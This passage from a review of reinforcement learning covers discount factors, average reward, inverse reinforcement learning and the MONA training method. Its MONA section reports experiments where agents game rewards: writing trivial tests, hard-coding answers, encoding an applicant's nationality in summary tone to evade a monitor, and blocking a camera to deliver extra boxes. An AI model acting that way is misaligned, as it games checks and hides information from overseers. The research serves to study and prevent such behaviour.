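right: 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ / (1 − γ²)

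The right loop is better when 2γ is above 1, so the best policy switches at γ = 0.5. Below that, the agent always goes left and earns half as much reward per step as it could.

The switching point depends on how long the better reward takes to arrive. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the reward of 2 comes after five steps. If both loops are five steps long, with the smaller reward on the first step of one and the 2 on the fifth step of the other, the switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.84. For a delay of a minute at ten decisions a second, it would come at about 0.9988, above the factor in most of the driving tasks.

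### One symbol for two discount factors

Knox points out that researchers use γ for two different things. The problem's discount factor is part of the task and determines how to calculate the return when comparing policies, and so which policy counts as best. The algorithmic discount factor is a training setting, which engineers lower to make learning more stable. It should be no higher than the problem's discount factor, and Knox reports that it is usually 0.99 or less in papers using neural networks.

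The returns in the review of driving rewards are undiscounted, although nearly all the reviewed papers used discounting in training. The difference is large for the original CARLA reward. Its first author suspects that training used γ = 0.99, and steps of 100 milliseconds are usual in that simulator. Without discounting, the return was 501 for a crash halfway along the 1 km route and 1,003 for arrival. With those training settings and a steady 60 km/h, the progress terms come to about 158 and 166. Measured from the start of the drive, the crash therefore reduces the return by about 5% instead of by half.

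A designer who confuses the two factors can misread either the task or the training. Copying 0.99 from the training code into the task definition implies that the stakeholder hardly cares about anything a minute away. A sound reward can look faulty if the designer judges a trained car only by undiscounted return and overlooks the lower factor used in training.

A lower training factor can still help an agent do well on the original problem. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why for temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of a state using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. They proved that training with a reduced γ produces exactly the same updates as training with the problem's own factor, γₑ, plus a penalty on large value estimates:

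penalty = λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ

The equivalence also requires multiplying the rewards by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. The penalty, which statisticians call regularisation, pulls estimates towards zero and so limits how much a few lucky or unlucky samples can distort them.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated 4 × 4 grid worlds, always measuring error against the true values at a discount factor of 0.99. Training with a lower factor gave clearly better estimates when data were scarce. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved between parts of the grid so slowly that a short sample represented the whole poorly. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well in these small tasks, though the two methods sometimes differed when a neural network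 estimated the values. Designers can therefore often get the benefit without shortening the horizon.

Lowering γ does not always steady training. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) reports that trucks trained with γ = 0.995 avoided collisions by slowing almost to a standstill. Factors of 0.95 and 0.90 removed this behaviour but left training unstable, and the researchers settled on 0.98. The near-standstill may have been the best policy at 0.995, in which case the reward gave too little weight to progress and lowering γ hid this fault without correcting it. The behaviour could also have resulted from poor training. Comparing the returns of a stationary truck and a moving one at 0.995 would help distinguish these explanations.

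### Tasks with an end

Knox advises defining every task that ends without discounting, whatever discount factor the algorithm uses. Discounting isn't needed to define such tasks, doesn't match how people weigh outcomes and makes returns harder to interpret.

In the grid world with −1 per step, a discounted return no longer counts the steps, which changes how the agent treats risk. Suppose one route always takes 150 steps and another takes 50 or 350 with equal probability. The stakeholder wants the shortest average time, so the first route is better, at 150 steps against 200. But with γ = 0.99, the first route has a return of −77.9 and the second has an expected return of −68.3, so the agent chooses the second. The discounted penalty levels off as the delay grows, so the agent loses little more by arriving very late than moderately late.

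*MILER* (2026), a study of driving agents that learn in simulation for use in the real world, follows this advice even in the algorithm. It sets γ = 1 to prevent hasty driving, because an agent with unlimited time to collect its reward has no need to take risks. This makes training harder and requires longer sequences of experience for each update. To keep the car from learning to stand still, the researchers start with milder penalties for collisions and other bad driving, then raise them to full strength over the first 2% of training. Knox and colleagues suggested this kind of rising penalty for crashes.

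Some faults in the reward do more damage without discounting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that learn from rewards given by a human trainer. People tended to give more positive than negative reward. When γ was high, this created "positive circuits", loops that yield net positive reward, like the one in the grid world with +1 for each step forward. Heavy discounting can make the agent prefer the goal again, but it doesn't correct the reward.

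Training runs also stop for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a time limit that keeps the computation manageable. Knox advises that the algorithm should then add its estimate of the last state's value, rather than treat the stop as a real ending after which no more reward can be earned. In the crowd-driving task, the researchers instead discarded every run that reached the 120-second limit, which made the value estimates somewhat too optimistic.

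### Tasks without an end

Routing internet traffic, managing warehouse stock and cooling a data centre are tasks with no natural end. Discounting keeps their returns finite, but Naik and colleagues argue that it doesn't define a best policy for the kind of agent people build.

A policy is usually defined as best if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate action for every state. In large tasks, the agent relies on a neural network or another approximation that cannot represent every policy, and the best policy it can represent may then depend on the starting state. Knox illustrates this with two policies in a grid world, each of which has the higher return from a different cell. A policy that would do better than both may be impossible to represent.

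A designer could break the tie by comparing returns from the task's starting states. But with γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the designer would be judging years of cooling a data centre almost entirely by the first minute, and the system might never be in those starting states again.

Naik and colleagues recommend ranking policies by average reward per step:

average reward = sum over states of (share of time spent in the state × expected reward there)

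Average reward is the measure used in the earlier example of the agent that got stuck at an instrumental goal. It gives every policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared regardless of what the agent can represent, and it doesn't require choosing a discount factor γ. In the two-loop task, the left loop has an average reward of 0.5 and the right loop has an average reward of 1.

Averaging a policy's discounted returns over the states it visits, weighted by the time it spends in each, gives its average reward divided by 1 − γ. This average therefore ranks policies in the same order as average reward does, whatever the γ. Standard algorithms instead pick the action with the highest discounted return from the current state. In the two-loop task at γ = 0.4, going left from s is worth 1.19 and going right is worth 0.95, so the agent goes left, although the right loop has the higher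 average at every γ.

Raising γ far enough would also correct the controller's choice, because every finite task has a critical value of γ above which the best discounted policy also has the best average reward. But that value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. Algorithms that maximise average reward directly, which researchers have developed since the 1990s, don't require the designer to find this value.

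Average reward also has drawbacks. It ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. An agent that loses a million points once and then follows the right loop for ever still averages 1, the same as an agent that never lost them. This is a serious defect if the machine could injure someone on its first day. The formula also assumes that a policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts, which fails if one mistake can permanently damage the system. Subramani and colleagues found that long-run average reward can express some tasks that other ways of stating objectives cannot, but misses some that those can express. None of the options they compared was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

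Some preferences over endless futures don't fit any fixed discount factor. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagines an agent walking forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back, and Pitis also assigns values to routes that include jumps. The values look reasonable, but no rewards for the three paths reproduce them at any fixed γ below 1. If the designer sets γ = 0.9 and fits the rewards to the high path and the routes with jumps, the low path comes out at −30 and the middle path at −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one.

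Pitis starts from seven axioms of rational choice and derives a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. This factor may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. He also shows that there is always an objective with a fixed γ that gives the best policy its correct value. However, that objective can give worse policies the wrong values, and an aligned objective has to rank those policies correctly too.

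### Setting the reward and the discount factor together

Few published studies vary the reward and the discount factor together in a realistic task. Booth and colleagues varied both, using thousands of rewards, but in the Hungry-Thirsty grid world. Driving researchers more often change one thing at a time. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) raises and lowers each of three reward weights (safety, progress and auxiliary) by 50%, keeping every other training setting fixed. The original weights gave the best balance, with a success rate of 81.8%, and halving the progress weight lowered success. Because γ was fixed, these results do not show whether other weights would have been better at a different γ.

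The clearest recent example of choosing both together comes from language models. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a step. They used this return:

return = γᴷ × (reward for a correct answer) + (reward for correct formatting)

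K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. Discounting here expresses a real preference for shorter reasoning, because long reasoning takes time and costs money. Ayoub and colleagues proved that, when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies and γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy is the one among the most accurate that reaches correct answers in the fewest steps.

If γ is too low, the model can get a higher return by reasoning less and answering less accurately. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 200 reasoning tokens and another is right 85% of the time after 100. The less accurate policy has the higher discounted return when γ is below about 0.9994. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer after 200 tokens is worth 13% of an immediate one.

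Ayoub and colleagues searched for the lowest γ that kept accuracy on the training problems at the undiscounted level. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average response from a small Qwen model fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. On harder problems, it fell from 491 to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. A suitable γ therefore existed for each model and problem set, though in a separate test lower values reduced accuracy. The search was possible because a program could check every answer. To run the same search, a designer of a driving agent would need an equally trustworthy measure of good driving.

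When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on the school problems fell by between half a point and one point. The model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They note that a popular training library from ByteDance discounts both the correctness and formatting rewards.

Their experiments covered single answers to mathematics problems. Joint tests of reward and discounting are also scarce for agents that use tools and work through long tasks, where the choice of what counts as a step matters even more. With γ = 0.999 per token, a reward keeps 10% of its weight after about 2,300 tokens. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens before a test checks its program, the result has about two billionths of its full weight at the start of the task. If the same γ applies once per tool call and the task takes 50 calls, the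 result has 95% of its full weight.

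## Experts who share a goal but look different distances ahead

A designer who can't decide on a reward or a discount factor could try to learn both from people who already do the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. In intensive care, for example, clinicians differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, treat the quicker clinicians as having a smaller discount factor, because they prioritise immediate changes in the patient's state. The clinicians may all share a goal, but an observer has to use the same actions to infer both what they value and how far ahead they look.

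### One choice with two explanations

Clinicians are the motivating example, but the experiments used three small simulated tasks. In the simplest, an agent can go straight to the finish, which is worth 10, or first go through one of two stops, worth 6 and 7, and collect the 10 one step later. An attempt to reach the finish directly succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the stop worth 6 and 60% for the stop worth 7. After a failure, the agent stays where it is and can try again. The direct route is best when γ is below about 0.43, the stop worth 6 is best from there to about 0.88, and the stop worth 7 is best above that.

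Suppose an expert with a discount factor of γ = 0.3 goes straight to the finish, but an observer assumes γ = 0.9. An expert that patient would have made a detour if the stops were worth much, so the observer concludes that they are worth little. If the finish is worth 10, going straight there makes sense at γ = 0.9 only if the two stops are worth less than about 1.1 and 1.6, respectively.

The opposite mistake makes the stops look too valuable. For any single expert, Yao and colleagues give a formula for a reward that explains the behaviour under the wrong discount factor:

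inferred reward(s) = true reward(s) + (true γ − assumed γ) × V(s)

V(s) is the expert's expected return from state s onwards. An expert with γ = 0.95 goes through the stop worth 7. If the observer assumes γ = 0, the formula gives that stop a reward of 7 + 0.95 × 10 = 16.5, more than the finish. The same mixture of reward and value left an agent waiting at an instrumental goal in an earlier example. The observer can't detect the error from the expert's behaviour, because the wrong reward and the wrong discount factor together reproduce that behaviour exactly. The error matters once someone changes the task or trains an agent with a different γ.

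### Fitting the reward and the discount factors together

Yao and colleagues search over possible discount factors for the experts. For each set of factors, their first algorithm looks for one shared reward that makes every expert's choices the best available by as wide a margin as possible. It finds the states where the experts' choices can be told apart and maximises the smallest margin there. Maximising the sum of the margins doesn't work. In the task with two stops, it gave the three experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, which made two experts who behaved differently indistinguishable, and it gave the stops no reward. A second algorithm, which also suits tasks with continuous states, assumes that experts act partly at random but choose better actions more often.

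Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience in all three tasks, but their estimates of the discount factors were less accurate. For experts with true discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, the second algorithm estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. A designer could use such estimates to tell which expert is more patient, but not to set γ for a new agent.

The learned rewards were mostly good enough to reuse. The researchers made 100 altered versions of each task and measured how much of the best possible return an agent lost by following the learned reward. The average loss was at most 4% in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm. In the sixth, the agent lost 21% on the task with two stops because the second algorithm learned the wrong reward for the starting state.

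These results depend on having three experts. When the experts acted partly at random, a search in steps of 0.01 showed that a reward could reproduce all three experts' behaviour only with the true discount factors. The second algorithm could still miss those factors because it accepts an approximate match. With two experts in the task with stops, each pair of different discount factors had a reward that fitted the experts' behaviour, and about 40% of those rewards led to losing more than half the achievable return in new tasks. An extra expert helps because their behaviour adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown value for each state and one unknown discount factor.

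### Two experts with known discount factors

Two experts can be enough if the observer knows how each one discounts, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved. Their experts also act partly at random, to a degree set by a number λ. If π(a | s) is the probability that an expert takes action a in state s, the reward must satisfy

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state)

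The observer can estimate the probabilities by watching for long enough, but cannot observe V directly. With one expert, any guess at V gives a reward that fits, so a task with 20 states leaves 20 numbers undetermined. A second expert with the same reward and a different γ gives a second expression for r(s, a). Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for every state and action, with only two unknown values for each state. If the actions differ enough in where they lead, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. If every action led to the same next state, patience would not affect the experts' choices, and the second expert would reveal nothing new.

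The proof assumes that the observer knows λ and exactly how the environment responds to each action. In practice the observer must estimate the experts' probabilities, and if the two discount factors are close, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The leftover constant is harmless in the endless tasks that Cao and colleagues study, but it can mislead an agent in tasks like the earlier grid world.

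The discount factors also have to be right. Yao and colleagues show that with the wrong ones, the equations may have no solution, or a single solution that isn't the true reward. Finding exactly one reward that fits is therefore not evidence that it is correct.

### Buying a gym membership

So far each expert has had a fixed discount factor, but experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounters. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so each further step of delay reduces the weight by a smaller fraction than the one before.

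Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the benefits one step later. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the task. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only discounting by a constant factor per step rules out such reversals in every task.

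A designer therefore has to decide what kind of agent the person is. A "resolute" agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate leave open which type describes people best.

Even an observer who knows the type and the value of k may not be able to tell what would be good for the person. The table compares the original rewards with another set.

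| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Under both sets of rewards, a hyperbolic discounter values the full plan at 1 at the start and, after buying the membership, values exercising at 1 less than going home. All three types of agent therefore behave the same way under either set. An assistant planning on the person's behalf with γ = 0.9 would value the full plan at 8.9 under the original rewards and −3.1 under the alternative ones, so it can't tell from the person's behaviour whether to recommend the membership.

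Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every task that must end within a fixed number of steps, unless the person's weight for a one-step delay equals the planner's γ. The problem also arises when the person and the planner both discount exponentially but at different rates, so watching someone with γ = 0.9 doesn't generally reveal the best policy at γ = 0.99. The theorems cover only one person's behaviour in one task, so observing more people or tasks might still narrow down the reward.

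### Averaging two patient experts' plans

Suppose the designer has correctly inferred the shared reward and the discount factors of two experts, 0.9 and 0.5. The obvious compromise is to average their evaluations of each plan. An immediate reward then has a weight of 1, a reward one step away has (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and a reward two steps away has (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The weight falls by 30% over the first step and 24% over the second, so the rate of decline falls with distance, much as it does for a hyperbolic discounter.

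The compromise's preferences also reverse over time, even though each expert it averages is consistent. Under the compromise, 10 after two steps is worth 5.30 and 7.2 after one step is worth 5.04, so waiting for the 10 ranks higher. One step later, the 7.2 is available at once and the 10 is one step away. They are now worth 7.2 and 7.0, so taking the 7.2 ranks higher.

No other way of combining them would avoid the problem in general. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers objectives that may belong to different people or compete within one person. He proves that no method of combining them can satisfy all of these axioms when their discount factors may differ:

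- **Coherence.** Each objective ranks lotteries without contradictions, and so does the combination. Adding the same chance of some third outcome to two options doesn't change their order, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
- **Consistency over time.** Today's ranking of plans for tomorrow matches tomorrow's ranking of the same plans.
- **Respect for indifference.** If every objective is indifferent between two options, the combination is indifferent too.
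- **Generality.** The method works for any set of objectives, and every objective can affect the result.

The proof builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that a coherent combination that respects indifference must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every state. If the first objective is indifferent between two plans and the second is not, only the second affects the combined ranking, so the combination must discount as the second does to stay consistent over time. Swapping their roles shows that it must also discount as the first does, which is possible only if the two discount factors are equal.

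### Work and play

In Pitis's single-state example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Work earns 0.3 on an objective with γ = 0.9, and play earns 0.5 on an objective with γ = 0.5. The agent adds the two discounted totals. The table shows how much each choice adds at different steps.

| When the choice happens | Work adds | Play adds |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| In one step | 0.27 | 0.25 |
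| In two steps | 0.243 | 0.125 |
| In ten steps | 0.105 | 0.0005 |
| At step ten, in a fresh plan | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. By step ten of that plan, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.3% of its original level. But an agent that makes a new plan at step ten resets the weight to its original level and decides to play. If it replans at every step, it always intends to work later but plays forever, for a total of 1.0, when working from the start would have given 3.0.

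### What a designer has to give up

The agent can keep to its plan if its rewards depend on history. After every step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and replans with the new weights. As a result, it plays once and works from then on. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective rather than the whole history, and ordinary algorithms still apply if the designer includes these numbers in the state.

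The drawback is that the agent's initial preferences control everything it does later. Restarting the agent would reset the weights, and it would play again. The method also doesn't determine the combination's discount factor. Pitis considers this choice a question of values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

He also proposes a compromise in which the influence of old preferences gradually fades. In a variant of the example, the agent at first prefers constant play, but over ten steps it comes to prefer playing once every ten steps. If the parameter for how strongly past preferences persist is set to 0.9, the best behaviour is to play once, work for 14 steps and then play every tenth step. Judged by the original preferences, this is worth 3.105, or 97% of the maximum, compared with 2.635 if the agent ignores past preferences entirely. The compromise lets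 the agent adapt, but the agent is no longer fully consistent.

Letting the discount factor vary with the state and action, as Pitis proposed in his earlier work on the cliff walker, doesn't solve the problem by itself. The impossibility theorem already allows for variable discounting, and the combined objective would still have to match both objectives' discount factors for every state and action. The designer would also have to elicit many more numbers. If some factors exceeded 1, the existing proofs that standard algorithms converge might not apply.

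A designer can instead accept the inconsistency and let the agent replan, which needs no extra memory. In the work example, replanning loses more than two thirds of the original plan's value. A sophisticated agent, which knows it will change its mind, does no better if its later choices don't depend on what it does today, because playing now still adds 0.5 and working adds only 0.3. Requiring the agent to work at every step yields 3.0, but gives up an initial turn of play that would have benefited the first plan without harming later ones.

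Imposing one discount factor on all the objectives removes the conflict but overrides how at least one person weighs the future. This may be easier to justify for the clinicians than for people with different life plans. Hospital units have their own protocols for taking patients off ventilators, so a discount factor inferred from a clinician's behaviour may reflect local rules more than how much the clinician cares about later outcomes.

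### Other tasks that need memory

Some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, even when only one person is involved. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a grid world that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

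A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent can take action A or B in each of two successive states. The designer will accept A then B, or B then A, but not the same action twice. If both acceptable policies earn the highest return, then A and B must both be best choices in each state, so an agent that picks A twice also earns the highest return. Recording the first action in the state would solve this, much as recording the weights solved the problem of work and play.

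Abel and colleagues found that some tasks can't be expressed with a Markov reward even when the designer also chooses γ. They also developed an efficient test that takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When they tried it on random tasks in small environments, almost every setting included some tasks with no suitable reward. The test requires an exact model of the environment. A task can also pass the test in each of several environments even though no single Markov reward expresses it in all of them.

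Memory doesn't help with every task. Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, describe an objective that requires a particular trajectory to occur with at least a given probability and gives no extra credit for a higher one. No function that scores individual trajectories can express this, even if it takes the whole history into account. If the threshold is 50%, guaranteed success and a 60% chance of success are equally good. But if a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to try, the chances fall to 50% and 30%, and only the first meets the threshold. Adding the same chance of failure to both options changes how they compare, which violates the coherence axiom.

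A designer could take that violation as a reason to reject the objective or to look beyond rewards, and Subramani and colleagues don't decide between the two. They also explain that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Pitis's earlier paper and a third paper each add slightly different axioms about behaviour over time to the usual ones for lotteries. Each paper proves that preferences satisfying its axioms fit a Markov reward if the discount factor can vary between transitions. The two experts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 can each satisfy such axioms, so checking each expert separately would not reveal the preference reversal in their average.

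## Rewarding one step at a time and leaving foresight to people

An agent that looks further ahead can find more long plans, including plans that earn reward in ways nobody intended. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training the agent to look only one step ahead and leaving foresight to an overseer, who judges how useful each step is likely to be. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI system. The method sets the reward and the horizon together, because an agent that ignores everything after the current step usually needs an extra reward to guide it through a long task.

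### The training rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA favours the action that maximises

rₜ + Aₜ

Aₜ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

At each step the agent acts and collects any immediate reward, and the overseer scores the action without seeing its eventual results. The algorithm then makes the action more or less likely in future, depending on the sum of the reward and the score. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues record whole trajectories, cut them into single steps, add the overseer's score to each step's reward and run a standard algorithm on the steps. If a later step earns a large reward, the earlier steps that made it possible get no credit for it.

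This amounts to setting γ = 0 after adding approval to the reward. Lowering the discount factor without setting it to zero would not have the same effect. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 twenty steps away still adds about 12 to the value of an action that leads to it, while under MONA it adds nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about MONA. It finds the best policy if the approval equals the return that the best policy would go on to earn, and the agent does at least as well as a human expert if the approval equals the return that the expert would earn by taking over. Both results measure success by the reward as written. If that reward is faulty, approval that perfectly predicts future reward brings back reward hacking, so the method is safe only to the extent that approval reflects what the overseer understands and endorses.

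### Tests that are too easy to fail

In the paper's first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of the first model's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code's reward.

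Suppose thorough tests score 1 and the code passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.9 and the code passes them all. Leaving aside discounting and the length penalty, ordinary training compares

thorough: 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 = 0.8

trivial: 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 = 1.09

and favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it compares only 0.1 with 0.09, so it favours thorough ones.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had to write code to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. For the same problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA's code did better on tests the agents never saw.

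In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who worked on the paper, why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never tried a scoring model that judged only correctness. With one, MONA would not favour either kind of test, and the result would depend on how the model behaved before training. Both methods used the same scoring model, so the comparison is still fair.

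### What the incentive argument covers

Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking "multi-step" when it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as writing an easy test and then exploiting it. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack, as long as the preparation looks no better than an honest step.

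The proof concerns what training rewards, so it does not guarantee how an agent will behave. The agent may have picked up long-term goals in some other way, or every step towards a harmful result may look good to the overseer.

The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA did nothing to prevent it. MONA also does not stop a chatbot from flattering a user who rates each reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect single-step failures more easily than failures spread over many steps.

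This makes step size important. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For a research assistant, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

### Loans and a blocked camera

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

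MONA reached roughly this level. Ordinary training went well beyond it, although the monitor almost never found anything to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. Given a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote favourably about her finances. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it stressed how little money she had left. Changing the nationality this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect MONA's.

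The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gains 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If delivering one box takes 8 steps and delivering both this way takes 20, the returns are 0.92 and 1.8.

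The researchers defined approval as the future reward that a well-behaved policy would earn from the next state. That policy would deliver only one box whether or not the camera was blocked, so blocking it earned no extra approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data released with the original code.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
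| Blocked the camera and delivered extra boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Delivered one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

Heath did not retrain these agents, so his figures confirm the published result but do not independently replicate it. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

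The researchers also tried horizons between one step and the full 50 in the grid world. The agent began to block the camera once its horizon was long enough to connect the blocking with the second box. When they added random errors to the approval, a one-step agent often failed at the task, and a longer horizon helped it succeed. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour without hacking.

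But a longer horizon doesn't always raise the return. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91.

### The cost in performance

MONA earned less of the measured reward in all three tasks, but the designers had made that reward faulty on purpose. They did not want the second box or the accuracy gained from nationality, so losing these did no harm. The team also built an auction task in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents never settled into collusion, and the team reports the task only in an appendix. The main experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent a hack that ordinary training finds, but they give little evidence of how much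 useful performance it loses when outcomes are a good measure of success.

The loan task was also easy for MONA. The overseer's approval didn't reward useful summaries, but the applications contained so few facts that the agent could simply repeat them. Lindner expects performance to drop when applications are long and summaries are short, unless the overseer also scores how informative the summary is.

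Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained this way may not learn some excellent strategies. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan is less pessimistic, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposes training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's evaluations to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

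A reader of *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper, asked whether the overseer might do just as well by choosing the actions itself. The reply was that true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, so the agents had improved on their starting models. This is weak evidence that approval alone can make an agent outperform its overseer, because rewards also came from running the code and checking the loan decisions, and because the researchers had told the agent, but not the scorer, to perform badly in the programming task.

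### When a forecast is easier than a verdict

Under MONA, people no longer have to judge long trajectories after the fact, but they must forecast the value of each step. Forecasting is easier when the step is short and its purpose is clear. Lindner says he often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself. People also make the forecast before the agent has had time to tamper with the evidence. In the earlier example of the failed software installation, an overseer who read the command in advance could object to the part that hid the error.

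Small mistakes by the overseer need not ruin the result. In Shah's example, an agent is booking a restaurant table, and its overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can then approve going back and clicking the right link, so the agent wastes a click but still books the table. Shah would also show the overseer the page that each click opens, which reveals the click's immediate consequence but not the final outcome.

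Forecasting is harder when a step's value depends on facts the overseer doesn't have. MONA would not have helped the customers in the simulated television shop, who believed the assistant's false claims. Farquhar and colleagues classify such failures as single-step. They warn that outcome-based feedback, Liang and colleagues' remedy, can encourage multi-step failures. They would instead keep the forecasts and give people better tools for checking each step. Which approach is safer depends on whether the more likely danger is a misleading answer or a long plan that corrupts the evaluation.

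Lindner considers systematic bias in the forecasts more dangerous than random errors like those in the grid world, because an overseer might consistently approve of steps that happen to set up a hack. He expects this to be uncommon but regards the question as open.

### Approval based on outcomes

A designer who distrusts people's forecasts may want to base approval on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate, frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to vary the tone of its summaries by nationality, which swayed the frozen model's decisions. Training only one step at a time did not help, because the approval for that step already included the later reward.

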